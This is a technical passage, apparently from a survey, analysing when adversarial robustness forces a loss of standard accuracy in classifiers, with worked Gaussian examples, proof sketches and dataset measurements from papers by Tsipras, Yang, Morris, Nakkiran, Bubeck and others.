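If an adversary can move x by up to ε = 0.5, a classifier with threshold c makes a robust error on a positive example when x ≤ c + 0.5 and on a negative one when x ≥ c − 0.5. These error rates are the same as those of threshold c with no adversary and class means of 0.5 and −0.5. With those means, a positive example is only e^x times as likely as a negative one to produce the value x, so the best threshold is ln 4, or about 1.386.

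Write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The two errors are

S = 0.2·Φ(c − 1) + 0.8·[1 − Φ(c + 1)]

R = 0.2·Φ(c − 0.5) + 0.8·[1 − Φ(c + 0.5)]

The table gives them for both optimal thresholds and for one in between. Its last two columns refer to unaltered inputs.

| Threshold c | Standard error | Robust error | Positives missed | Negatives misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
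| 0.693 | 11.2% | 20.8% | 37.9% | 4.5% |
| 1 | 11.8% | 19.2% | 50.0% | 2.3% |
| 1.386 | 13.7% | 18.6% | 65.0% | 0.9% |

Moving from the most accurate threshold to the most robust one raises standard error by 2.5 points and lowers robust error by 2.2 points. A threshold of 1 achieves three-quarters of the reduction in robust error with a quarter of the increase in standard error, because standard error hardly changes near its minimum.

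Lowering the robust error here means misclassifying more of the rare class. The most robust classifier misses 65% of positive examples even without an attack. A classifier that always answers −1 would have a robust error of 20%, only 1.4 points higher than that of the most robust classifier. Few people would want the most robust threshold if the positives were tumours or fraudulent payments.

The trade-off disappears when there are equal numbers of positives and negatives, because the thresholds that minimize standard error and robust error are then both zero for any budget ε below 1. At ε = 0.5, an adversary still raises the error from 15.9% to 30.9%, but no other classifier has a lower robust error.

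### Why no classifier escapes

Dobriban and colleagues prove that a more elaborate classifier, such as one that divides the line into many intervals, can't do better than a single threshold on this kind of data. For any classifier, some threshold has a standard error and a robust error that are both at least as low.

Their proof relies on a fact about normal distributions. If all regions with the same probability are enlarged by a distance ε in every direction, a half-line gains the least probability. In more dimensions, the region that gains the least is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The adversary enlarges the set of misclassified inputs in the same way.

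The argument then has three steps:

1. Take the region where the classifier answers −1, and replace it with a half-line extending to the left that has the same probability under the positive distribution. The classifier misses as many positives as before on unaltered inputs, and no more than before under attack.
2. Replace the region where it answers +1 with a half-line extending to the right, chosen in the same way using the negative distribution.
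3. The two half-lines together cover the whole line and may overlap. Shrink them until they meet at a single threshold. Shrinking a region never adds errors, so neither the standard error nor the robust error rises.

The two half-lines cover the line because of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on statistical tests. Among all regions with a given probability under the positive distribution, a left half-line has the highest probability under the negative one. It therefore includes at least as many negatives as the original region, so there is no gap between the two half-lines.

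In higher dimensions, the class means are μ and −μ, and the adversary can move each input by an ℓ2 distance of up to ε, which is smaller than the length of μ. The best robust classifier is the Bayes classifier for the problem in which each mean is moved a distance ε towards the other. Its boundary is parallel to the ordinary Bayes boundary, so the two classifiers differ only in their threshold. No classifier, including a deep network, can achieve a better trade-off than the classifiers with thresholds between these two, so moving the threshold from one optimum to the other traces out the entire trade-off curve.

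A third class can make the change more drastic. Dobriban and colleagues consider three classes centred at −μ, 0 and μ on a line, with the middle class making up 30% of the examples. The Bayes classifier assigns inputs around zero to the middle class, but a classifier that never predicts that class has a lower robust error. In such cases, a tiny increase in the budget can make the best robust classifier stop predicting a class altogether.

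The result for equal classes depends on the ℓ2 norm. An ℓ∞ adversary can shift every feature by the full budget ε, so a feature with a small mean loses a larger share of its usefulness than one with a large mean. Dobriban and colleagues show that the best robust linear classifier shrinks each feature's mean toward zero by ε, stopping at zero, and uses the reduced means as weights. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) proves that no non-linear classifier has a lower robust error against this adversary than the best linear one.

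For example, take two equally common classes with means at (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5), independent features of variance 1 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5. The Bayes classifier uses both features and has a standard error of 13.2% and a robust error of 32.7%. The best robust classifier ignores the second feature, since the adversary can cancel it completely. Its standard error is 15.9% and its robust error is 30.9%. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, robustness also requires discarding useful but fragile features.

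### A lower bound for steep predictors

Each of these proofs depends on a particular distribution. In *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, Bahmani (2025) derives an inequality for average losses, instead of error rates, that holds for any data and any predictor. The standard risk is the average loss on unaltered inputs, and the adversarial risk is the average of the highest loss the adversary can cause on each input.

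Take half the squared loss, ½(f(x) − y)². Bahmani measures how steep a predictor is near the data by its mean local sharpness:

M(f) = average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of (f(x + δ) − f(x))² ]

This is the squared change in output that the adversary can cause, averaged over inputs. It resembles the Lipschitz constant, but a steep slope counts only if it lies within reach of the data. The inequality is

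standard risk + adversarial risk ≥ M(f)/6.

It follows from the fact that one label can't be close to two very different outputs. For any change δ,

f(x + δ) − f(x) = [f(x + δ) − y] + [y − f(x)].

The square of a sum of two numbers is at most twice the sum of their squares, so

(f(x + δ) − f(x))² ≤ 2(f(x + δ) − y)² + 2(f(x) − y)².

The right-hand side is four times the sum of the two losses. For the δ that makes the left-hand side largest, the loss at x + δ is no greater than the highest loss the adversary can cause, so averaging over the data gives M(f) ≤ 4 × (standard risk + adversarial risk).

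The sum of the risks is therefore at least M(f)/4, which is stronger than the stated bound of M(f)/6. Bahmani's smaller constant comes from a more general inequality in which the two losses may involve different labels. When the labels differ, the difference between the outputs splits into three terms instead of two, and the square of a sum of three numbers can be up to three times the sum of their squares.

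The same bound of one sixth holds for cross-entropy with several classes. The output is a list of probabilities, and M(f) uses the square of the sum of the absolute changes in them. By Pinsker's inequality, the cross-entropy is at least half the square of the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and the label, and the rest of the argument is the same.

### When steepness implies a trade-off

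The inequality applies to one predictor at a time. If f is accurate but steep, its adversarial risk must be high. But another predictor may be just as accurate and much flatter.

An accurate predictor can be fragile even when the data don't force a choice between accuracy and robustness. Suppose the only inputs are −1 and 1, each with itself as its label, and the budget is 0.5. A predictor that outputs the right label at exactly these two points and the opposite label everywhere else has a standard risk of zero. Its mean local sharpness is 4, so its adversarial risk must be at least 4/6, and is in fact 2. The sign function also has a standard risk of zero, but no allowed change to either input affects its output, so its mean local sharpness and adversarial risk are both zero.

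To derive a trade-off from the bound, one must show that every predictor with nearly the lowest standard risk is steep near the data. In Bahmani's statement of this condition, robustness requires giving up accuracy if no nearly optimal predictor is smooth. For accuracy and robustness to have incompatible optima, some less accurate predictor must also have a lower adversarial risk. Otherwise the accurate predictors might also be the most robust, as happens when two equally common classes have bell-curve distributions and the adversary is ℓ2.

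The alternating stretches meet both conditions. A predictor with almost no squared loss must output close to −1 on most of each negative stretch and close to 1 on most of each positive one. Nearly every point is within the budget of a stretch with the other label, so the mean local sharpness is close to 4 and the adversarial risk is at least about 0.67. A predictor that always outputs zero has an adversarial risk of 0.5. The trade-off therefore exists in squared loss as well as in error rates.

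The first condition is usually hard to check because it involves every accurate predictor. Restricting the set of predictors makes this easier. For a linear predictor with weight vector w and an ℓ2 budget of ε, the output changes by at most ε‖w‖, so the mean local sharpness is ε²‖w‖². If the features vary in every direction, all accurate linear predictors have nearly the same weights and are about equally steep. Bahmani works out a broader case, in which the output is a power of a linear function, and finds that higher powers make robustness harder to achieve. A trade-off found within a restricted family may come from the restriction rather than the data, since a predictor outside the family might be both accurate and flat.

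Bahmani also gives a version for error rates, in which S(f) + R(f) is at least the susceptibility, the share of inputs on which the adversary can change the answer. This adds little to the definitions, since R(f) alone is at least that large.

### Evidence that an adversary can erase

In all the distributions that force a choice, the adversary's budget is large enough to destroy evidence about the label. Liu calls a perturbation relevant if it changes the true class of the input and irrelevant if it doesn't. On the alternating stretches, the damaging perturbations are relevant. With the weak features and the bell curves, the altered input has no definite true class, because the same input can come with either label. But the adversary can turn an input that probably belongs to one class into an input that would normally belong to the other, and an accurate classifier has to predict that other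 class.

An attack that weakens the evidence raises the robust error, but it forces a choice between accuracy and robustness only if it also changes how a classifier should weigh the evidence that remains. An attack on the weak features leaves x₁ intact, so a robust classifier relies on x₁. An attack on the unequal bell curves makes x less informative, but negatives are still four times as common, so a robust classifier predicts −1 more often. When the two classes are equally common and the budget is in ℓ2, the attack weakens the only evidence there is but doesn't change the best way to use it, so one classifier still minimizes both the standard and the robust error.

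These constructions show that making a classifier robust can lower its accuracy even with perfect training. But they apply to photographs only if perturbations of the usual size can erase evidence in photographs, and Yang and colleagues dispute this based on their measurements.

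## Data on which one classifier can be accurate and robust

If the classes are far enough apart, no adversary within the budget can make an input of one class look like an input of the other, and one classifier can make no standard or robust errors. Yang and colleagues prove this and argue that photographs meet the condition.

### Classes with a gap between them

Suppose every input that can occur has a single correct label, and any two inputs with different labels are at least 2r apart. Let dist(x, +) be the distance from x to the nearest possible positive input, and dist(x, −) the distance to the nearest possible negative one. The classifier uses the score

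f(x) = [dist(x, −) − dist(x, +)] / 2r,

so it answers +1 when x is closer to the positives. An earlier version of the work, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Through Local Lipschitzness*, has a short proof that this classifier makes no mistakes:

1. By the triangle inequality, moving x changes each of the two distances by at most the length of the move. Their difference changes by at most twice that length, and dividing by 2r gives a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r.
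2. If x is a positive input, dist(x, +) is zero and dist(x, −) is at least 2r, so f(x) ≥ 1. If x is a negative input, f(x) ≤ −1 for the same reason.
3. The certified radius is the size of the score divided by the Lipschitz bound, so it is at least 1 ÷ (1/r) = r.

The standard error is therefore zero, and so is the robust error for any budget ε below r. At ε = r the guarantee can fail, because a positive and a negative input exactly 2r apart can both be perturbed to the point halfway between them.

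With more than two classes, the classifier computes the distance to each class, divides it by r and picks the class with the lowest result. For a data point, the result is 0 for the correct class and at least 2 for every other class. Moving the point by less than r changes each result by less than 1, so the correct class still has the lowest.

### How far apart the images are

Yang and colleagues measured the gap in four image datasets, using the ℓ∞ norm and pixel values between 0 and 1. MNIST contains handwritten digits, SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet groups some ImageNet photographs into nine classes. For each dataset, they found the smallest distance between two training images with different labels and the smallest distance between a test image and a training image with a different label. The last column gives the ratio of r, which is half the first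 distance, to the budget.

| Dataset | Budget ε | Training to training | Test to training | r/ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 18 |

The theorem needs r/ε to be above 1, and all four datasets pass.

They first had to remove three of the 73,257 SVHN training images. One image appears twice, once labelled "one" and once "five", and another house number has a clearly wrong label. They also removed two very noisy images and three pairs of duplicates from the Restricted ImageNet training set. Each pair had one copy labelled as a cat and the other as a dog. These exclusions hardly affect the error rates, since a classifier need only get one image of each duplicated pair wrong. But the duplicates show that the labelling process sometimes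 gives the same image two labels, so the underlying classes aren't strictly separated.

### From separated samples to separated classes

The theorem is about every image that could occur, but the measurements cover only the images in the datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that images close to another class must be rare, because none turned up in the test sets.

That reply is weaker than it looks because it only concerns distances to 50,000 particular training images. None of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images lies within 2ε of a training image from another class, so it's safe to say that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 new images would. But there are vastly more possible photographs of dogs than the 5,000 in the training set, and a new photograph of a cat could be that close to one outside it.

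Their own control experiment shows that the test is easy to pass. They gave the images random labels and measured the distances again. On CIFAR-10, the smallest distance between differently labelled images was 0.125 within the training set and 0.098 between the test and training sets. Both exceed 2ε, which is 0.062, so CIFAR-10 still passes, even though no classifier can be expected to predict the random label of a new image more than 10% of the time.

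Yang and colleagues point out that the smallest distances are larger with the real labels, which is some evidence that the real classes are better separated. But the average distances barely differ. A CIFAR-10 training image is on average 0.479 from the nearest image with a different real label and 0.476 from the nearest with a different random label. The images are so sparse that even close neighbours, whatever their class, are typically about 15 times the perturbation budget apart.

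Even if the classes are separated, the theorem doesn't show how to find the classifier. The classifier's score depends on an image's distance to every possible dog and cat. If a designer uses the training images instead, the classifier gives each new image the label of its nearest training image. A new photograph of a dog might be 0.3 from the nearest training cat and 0.4 from the nearest training dog, so the classifier would call it a cat even though the classes are well separated. The earlier version of the paper acknowledges that a good function may exist but be hard to find from a sparse sample.

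### What trained networks do

To check that ordinary networks can represent such a function, Yang and colleagues trained some networks on the test images. On CIFAR-10, the trained network had a standard accuracy of 100.00% and a robust accuracy of 99.99% on those images. The architecture is therefore flexible enough to be accurate and robust on 10,000 photographs. The network may not do as well on new photographs, since one this flexible may simply memorise those it has seen.

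They then trained networks in the usual way. To measure how steep each one was near the test images, they searched within the budget for the change to each image with the highest ratio of output change to input change, then averaged these ratios. The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 results. The attack took only ten gradient steps, so it was weaker than AutoAttack. Gradient regularisation penalises steep slopes in the loss at the training images, and TRADES is the training objective of Zhang and colleagues.

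| Training method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Local steepness | Robust accuracy on training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.81% | 0.00% | 426 | 0.00% |
| Gradient regularisation | 80.74% | 21.32% | 29 | 25.26% |
| Adversarial training | 83.51% | 43.51% | 26 | 93.45% |
| TRADES | 84.46% | 48.58% | 13 | 91.23% |

Flatter networks were mostly more robust, as the theorem would suggest, but the relationship is loose. A network trained with gradient regularisation was almost as flat as an adversarially trained one but had half its robust accuracy. On Restricted ImageNet, a TRADES network was more than twice as steep as the gradient-regularised one but had higher robust accuracy, 79.90% compared with 62.14%. Robustness depends on the size of a network's scores as well as on their slope.

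The last column matters more for the question of a trade-off. The adversarially trained network had a standard accuracy of 99.84% and a robust accuracy of about 93% on its training images. On new images, its standard accuracy was 16 points lower and its robust accuracy 50 points lower, whereas the ordinary network's standard accuracy fell by only 6 points. The adversarially trained network was both accurate and robust on its training images, so the difficulty was in generalising to new ones.

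Yang and colleagues tried to reduce this loss with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of a network during training and usually helps it to generalise. On SVHN, dropout raised the standard accuracy of a TRADES network from 91.85% to 94.00% and its robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. An ordinary network with dropout reached 96.66% standard accuracy, so more than half of the gap remained. The gains on CIFAR-10 were smaller, and adding dropout to adversarial training lowered robust accuracy there by 0.4 points. Each figure comes from a single training run.

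They conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods and isn't inherent. The experiments do show that better training can improve both accuracies, but the claim that the trade-off isn't inherent still depends on generalizing from sampled images to whole classes.

### When the classes overlap

If the same input can carry either label, there is no gap between the classes and the separation theorem doesn't apply. For this case, researchers have used geometry to study how far the boundary of the most robust classifier lies from the Bayes boundary.

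Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, describe a two-class classifier by the region A in which it answers +1. They write its robust error as

R(A) = S(A) + ε · P(A),

where P(A) is the boundary error divided by ε. For a small budget, the boundary error comes from inputs in a thin strip along the edge of A. P(A) is then roughly the length of that edge, with more weight where there are more data. Minimising robust error therefore means minimising standard error plus a charge for having a long boundary in crowded places. They also prove that a minimiser exists under mild conditions.

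Several Bayes classifiers can exist, for example when both labels are equally probable throughout a region. *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* (Bungert and Stinson, 2022) shows that as ε shrinks to zero, adversarial training selects the Bayes classifier with the shortest boundary in this weighted sense.

*Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (Morris and Murray, 2024) proved convergence in a stricter sense, using the Hausdorff distance, which is the greatest distance from any point of one region to the other region. A long, thin spike has almost no area, but it can make the Hausdorff distance large.

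In October 2026, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, established how fast the two regions approach each other. Within any bounded part of the input space, the Hausdorff distance between the most robust region and the Bayes region is at most of order

- √ε if the Bayes boundary is Lipschitz, which allows corners but no infinitely sharp cusps;
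- ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth, so that its direction changes at a limited rate.

For an ℓ∞ budget, "smooth" has a different meaning that admits some shapes with flat sides, including cubes.

Both results assume that the data are non-degenerate. Let p₊(x) and p₋(x) be the densities of the two classes, each multiplied by the class's share of the data. The densities must be continuous, and at every point at least one of them must be positive. Near the Bayes boundary, where p₊ = p₋, neither may change too fast, and the difference between them must grow at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary:

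|p₊(x) − p₋(x)| ≥ k · (distance from x to the boundary), for some k > 0.

Without the last condition, the two classes could be almost equally probable over a wide area, and a tiny budget might move the best boundary right across it. Requiring data everywhere rules out an empty gap between the classes, so these results and the separation theorem cover different cases.

### Why the robust boundary stays close

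Morris and colleagues show that the most robust classifier cannot answer +1 at a point more than a certain distance outside the Bayes region. If it did, cutting a ball out of its positive region would lower its robust error, so it would not be the most robust.

The cut has to extend ε beyond a ball of radius r, so that no adversary can move a negative input from inside the ball into what remains of the region. Negative inputs in the ball are then no longer robust errors. Some positive inputs become robust errors, but all of them lie in a slightly larger ball of radius r + 2ε. In d dimensions the larger ball has ((r + 2ε)/r)^d times the volume of the smaller one, which makes it larger by a fraction of about 2dε/r when ε is small. Negatives outnumber positives here by a margin of at least order kD, so the cut reduces robust error if kD is larger than some multiple of ε/r.

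The possible size of the ball depends on the boundary of the Bayes region. Near a corner, the ball's radius may have to be comparable to D. We then compare kD with ε/D, and the cut helps once D exceeds order √ε. A ball of fixed radius fits beside a smooth boundary, so there the cut already helps once D exceeds order ε. The same argument with the labels exchanged applies to points where the robust classifier wrongly outputs −1.

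A wedge-shaped Bayes region shows why corners are worse. Rounding off its tip at scale s shortens the boundary by order s, which reduces the boundary error by order εs. It also misclassifies an area of order s² in which the densities differ by order s, which adds order s³ to the standard error. The two effects balance when s is of order √ε. Morris and colleagues do this calculation with a simplified version of the robust error and one family of rounded shapes, so they call the rate only "likely optimal".

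The earlier bound of Morris and Murray was of order ε^(1/(d+2)), which is very weak in high dimensions. Halving it requires shrinking the budget ε by a factor of 2^(d+2), which is 16 in two dimensions but a 926-digit number for CIFAR-10 images, where d = 3,072. Halving the new bounds requires a factor of 4 for boundaries with corners and 2 for smooth ones, in any dimension.

The bound still depends on the dimension d through its constants. In the smooth case, the constant in the proof grows in proportion to d. For CIFAR-10 with a budget of ε = 8/255, d times ε is about 96, while the ℓ∞ distance between two images is at most 1. Unless the rest of the constant is very small, the bound does not restrict the boundary for such images.

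### What a small shift costs

A boundary can move some way without adding many mistakes. Let s be the distance from the Bayes boundary, and suppose that on the negative side p₋ exceeds p₊ by about m·s, as happens when the two densities cross linearly. If the boundary moves a distance h into the negative side, the classifier answers +1 on the strip between 0 and h. The extra standard error per unit length of boundary is

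∫₀ʰ m·s ds = m·h²/2.

For inputs nearest the old boundary, the two labels are almost equally likely, so changing the prediction there adds very little standard error. If the boundary shifts by order ε, the standard error increases by only order ε².

If the boundary has corners, a shift of order √ε would add at most order ε to the standard error, by the same formula. The same bound follows without any geometry, because the standard error of the most robust classifier can't exceed its robust error, which can't exceed the robust error of the Bayes classifier. The extra standard error is therefore at most the boundary error of the Bayes classifier, which is normally of order ε. The √ε result describes the shape of the robust region, while the result for smooth boundaries also improves the bound on accuracy.

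The two unequal bell curves from the previous section show almost no trade-off at a budget of 0.1. The most robust threshold is 0.770 and the Bayes threshold is 0.693. Moving from the Bayes threshold to the robust one raises the standard error from 11.21% to 11.25% and lowers the robust error from 12.81% to 12.76%. At a budget of 0.5, the same move raised the standard error by 2.5 points. The adversary still does harm at the smaller budget, since the robust error is higher than the standard error at both thresholds.

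### How many examples the guarantee needs

Morris and colleagues also prove a version for a finite training set, in which the classifier minimises the robust error on n examples. The √ε and ε bounds hold with high probability if n is large enough. Leaving out logarithms and constants, n must be at least about ε^(−3d/2) for boundaries with corners and slightly more than ε^(−2d) for smooth ones. With ten features (d = 10) and ε = 0.1, these requirements are 10¹⁵ and 10²⁰ examples. For CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255, the requirement for smooth boundaries is a number with more than 9,000 digits.

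The proof works with these numbers of examples, but fewer might be enough. Morris and colleagues expect about ε^(−d) examples to be enough for a smooth boundary, because the sample must then contain a point in every ball of radius ε. With ten features, that is still 10¹⁰ examples. As with the separation theorem, an accurate and robust classifier can exist even if no realistic training set is known to be enough to find it.

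### The budget compared with the gap

The size of the budget can reconcile the result of Morris and colleagues with the construction of Tsipras and colleagues. Morris and colleagues describe that construction as a result about linear classifiers and suggest that more flexible classifiers avoid the conflict between accuracy and robustness. But the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues covers every classifier, so flexibility can't reconcile the two results.

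For example, suppose 80% of inputs are at −1 with a negative label, and the other 20% are at 1 with a positive label. The gap between the two classes is then 2.

| Budget | Lowest robust error | Lowest robust error with no standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| ε < 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 ≤ ε < 2 | 20% | 20% |
| ε ≥ 2 | 20% | 100% |

The separation theorem applies to the first row. In the second, the adversary can move both kinds of input to the same point, so some robust errors are unavoidable. But a classifier with its threshold just below 1 is robust on all the negatives and still classifies every unaltered input correctly. The adversary can move each input to the position of the other only in the third row. There, a classifier that gets both inputs right is always vulnerable, and one that answers −1 everywhere is more robust.

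The second row's lack of a trade-off holds for any data in which each input has one label and the gap between classes is wider than ε. On such data, correcting any classifier's answer at every input that can occur reduces its standard error to zero. Its robust error doesn't rise, because a corrected answer could only harm inputs of the other class, and none of those is within ε. A forced choice between accuracy and robustness on separated data therefore requires ε to be at least as large as the gap. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, a true gap of 0.032 would be enough to rule out a forced choice among all possible classifiers, although the separation theorem requires about twice that gap to rule out robust errors as well.

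Overlapping classes have no gap between them, but distance matters in a similar way. The bound of Tsipras and colleagues starts to apply when the budget equals the distance between the two class means of each weak feature. The bounds of Morris and colleagues, by contrast, are useful when the budget is small compared with the distance over which one class gives way to the other. They hold for every ε up to 1, but for the larger budgets in that range the constant in the proof is so large that the bound exceeds the width of the region under study.

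## Limits set by the family of classifiers

The bounds of Morris and colleagues and the separation theorem of Yang and colleagues apply when the classifier can be any function from inputs to labels. Designers choose from a much smaller family of functions, which may contain no classifier that is both accurate and robust, even when the data allow one.

### A task that defeats linear classifiers

*Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives an example in which the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Given y, each of d features independently equals y with probability 0.51 and −y with probability 0.49. The adversary has an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5.

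With d = 40,000, the sum of the features has a mean of 800y and a standard deviation of 200, so a classifier that predicts the sign of the sum has a standard error of 0.003%. Random noise of up to 0.5 in every feature raises the error to 0.006%. But an adversary with the same limit can shift the sum by 20,000, so the robust error is almost 100%.

A slightly more complex classifier rounds every feature to the nearer of −1 and 1 before adding them. Rounding undoes any change the adversary can make, so the standard and robust errors are both 0.003%. A classifier can therefore be both accurate and robust on these data.

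Linear classifiers force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Suppose a linear classifier adds up k of the features and ignores the rest. The adversary can shift each of these k features by 0.5 towards the wrong label, so the classifier remains correct only if more than three-quarters of them agree with the true label.

| Features used | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.0% | 49.0% |
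| 5 | 48.1% | 80.0% |
| 101 | 42.0% | over 99.999% |
| 40,000 | 0.003% | practically 100% |

For linear classifiers whose weights are all 0 or 1, Nakkiran proves that

R(f) + S(f)^κ ≥ 1,

where κ is a positive constant that depends on the budget but not on d. The proof compares how robust accuracy and standard error change with k. Robust accuracy falls at least exponentially as k grows. Standard error can't fall faster than 0.49^k, because the classifier is certainly wrong when all k features are.

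At a budget of 0.5, the proof gives a κ of about 0.16, so a classifier with a standard error of 1% has a robust accuracy of at most 48%. Its actual robust accuracy is far lower, because it needs about 13,500 features to reach that standard error, and with that many features the attack almost always changes its answer.

Morris and colleagues quote the inequality for linear classifiers in general, but the proof covers only weights of 0 and 1. For arbitrary weights, Nakkiran's argument shows only that the robust error is at least 11% at this budget. The paper also mistakenly gives the mean of y times a feature as 0.01 instead of 0.02, so the results need a budget above 0.02.

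Nakkiran suggests that the trade-off seen in practice may also arise because current classifiers are too simple, even though the task itself doesn't require a trade-off. Because people seem to be robust, he assumes that robust image classifiers exist. The suggestion is plausible, but this example is weak evidence for it, since even a small neural network can round its inputs.

### A task that defeats every practical classifier

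Rounding can't solve Nakkiran's other construction. Let z be a random string of bits, and let g be a function that gives each string a label with no pattern to it. The input consists of z and one extra number, which is ε if the label is +1 and 0 if it is −1. The budget ε is less than ½.

A classifier that reads only the extra number makes no standard errors. But the adversary can switch that number between 0 and ε, so a robust classifier has to work out g(z) from the bits. It can round the bits and look up the answer in a table, which gives a robust error of zero, but for 50 bits the table has about 10¹⁵ entries. When g is a random function, a classifier that runs much faster than exponential time cannot do noticeably better than guessing, so its robust error is at least about 50%.

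The trade-off for these faster classifiers is as strict as the one on the alternating stretches. On strings where the classifier gives the same answer whether the extra number is 0 or ε, it must be right about half the time, because otherwise it would predict g better than guessing. The wrong answers are standard errors, and only the right ones can count towards robust accuracy, so robust accuracy is at most about equal to the standard error.

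Nakkiran concedes that such a function is unlikely to occur in nature. A more realistic version would use a g that is too hard only for neural networks of a certain size, so the required network size would matter.

### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) relates a model's size to its Lipschitz constant. The model has p parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and is trained on n examples with d features each. The labels lie between −1 and 1 and are noisy, meaning the same input can have different labels. Let σ² be the variance of the label for a given input, averaged over inputs. The best possible model predicts the average label for each input, and its average squared loss on new data is σ².

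A model can get below σ² on its training examples by fitting their noise. Bubeck and Sellke prove that if its average training loss is at most σ² − τ for some τ > 0, then with high probability

Lipschitz constant ≥ C · (τ/σ) · √(nd/p),

where C hides constants and logarithms. This holds for every model in the family at once.

The inputs must satisfy isoperimetry. For any bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L, and any s ≥ 0,

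Pr[ |f(x) − average of f| ≥ s ] ≤ 2·exp(−ds²/(2cL²)),

where c is a constant of the distribution. In high dimensions, a function that isn't steep is therefore nearly constant over the data. Points spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 satisfy this condition, and so do normally distributed inputs scaled to a typical length of 1. The theorem also covers mixtures of a limited number of such distributions.

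The label noise is just as necessary. Without it, the family might contain a smooth function with no errors at all, and no lower bound could hold. With it, the proof can count how many functions would be needed to match the noise by chance:

1. Write each label as the average label for its input plus a noise term. A model whose training loss is τ below σ² must be correlated with the noise. The average product of its output and the noise has to be at least τ/4.
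2. Take one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L. By isoperimetry, its outputs differ from their average by only about L/√d, so they can hardly follow the noise. The probability of a large enough correlation is at most about exp(−τ²nd/(σ²L²)), leaving out constants.
3. Cover the range of possible parameters with a fine grid, so that every model is close to one on the grid. Apart from logarithms, the grid has about e^p points. The probability that any of them fits is at most their number times the probability in step 2, which is tiny unless p is at least about τ²nd/(σ²L²). Solving for L gives the bound.

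The parameters must be limited in size. Otherwise a single number with enough digits could encode a huge list of functions, and counting parameters would be meaningless.

The bound has roughly the right form. On the unit sphere, the training points are nearly always at least 1 apart, so a model can place a smooth bump at each point, with a height that matches the label. This model needs n(d + 1) parameters for the positions and heights, and its Lipschitz constant doesn't grow with n or d. With fewer parameters, the same construction works on inputs projected into fewer dimensions, and its Lipschitz constant is of order √(nd/p).

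CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 and d = 3,072. The table gives √(nd/p) for models of different sizes. The last column gives the certified radius at a score of 1 if the Lipschitz constant equals √(nd/p), in units where a typical input has length 1.

| Parameters | √(nd/p) | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 55 | 0.018 |
| 5 million | 5.5 | 0.18 |
| 50 million | 1.8 | 0.57 |
| 154 million | 1 | 1 |

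Multiplying the number of parameters by 100 divides the bound by 10. These numbers leave out constant factors that severely weaken the bound. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) gives a version with an explicit factor of τ/512, where τ is at most 1. With this factor, the proven bound is below 0.11 even for the smallest model in the table. Any function that outputs 1 and −1 at two points of the unit sphere already has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1, because the points are at most 2 apart. The theorem describes how the required Lipschitz constant changes with n, d and p, but it places no useful limit on a network for CIFAR-10.

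The isoperimetry assumption is also hard to drop. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) removes it, but for arbitrary data the bound is only of order n^(1/d), which is 1.004 for CIFAR-10.

### A speculative prediction for real networks

Bubeck and Sellke compare their formula with the networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on MNIST. Robust accuracy jumped from roughly 10% to 90% at about 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. Images probably vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels, so Bubeck and Sellke replace the input dimension d in their formula with an effective dimension of 15 to 150. The formula then gives an estimate of 1 to 10 million parameters, which is closer to the MNIST results than the old rule of thumb of one parameter per training example.

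Bubeck and Sellke estimate that robust networks for ImageNet need 10 to 100 billion parameters, while those of the time had 100 million to 1 billion. This gap would explain the poor robustness on ImageNet, but the estimate depends heavily on the effective dimension of the data. They also cite an estimate of about 40 for that dimension, which, with 14 million images, gives 560 million parameters, a size that robust networks had already reached. They warn, however, that data confined to a small region may behave as if its dimension were higher.

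Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative. It also equates robust accuracy on new images under an ℓ∞ attack with a small ℓ2 Lipschitz constant and a low training loss.

### From a steep slope to a successful attack

A large Lipschitz constant doesn't prove that an adversary can succeed, as Hein and Andriushchenko's nearly flat classifier showed. Bubeck and Sellke's theorem applies only to a function's maximum slope, and they note that a function can fit the training data exactly even though its average squared slope is exponentially small.

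The theorem also doesn't apply to the most accurate predictor, which outputs the average label for each input. This predictor may be both smooth and simple, and its training loss is about σ², which is not below the noise level. Fitting the noise lowers the training loss without improving predictions on new inputs. Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training at the noise level would avoid the need for a large model. So the theorem establishes a trade-off between training loss and smoothness, but not between standard error and robust error.

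Having enough parameters doesn't guarantee a good model either. The bumps fit every training label with a small Lipschitz constant, but nearly all new inputs on the sphere lie outside every bump, where the output is zero. Under isoperimetry, every smooth function is nearly constant on most new inputs. With d = 3,072, c = 1 and a Lipschitz constant of 1, outputs on new inputs typically differ from their average by only about 0.02. If the data come from a mixture, a smooth function's outputs can vary more, because it can have a different average on each component, for example on each class.

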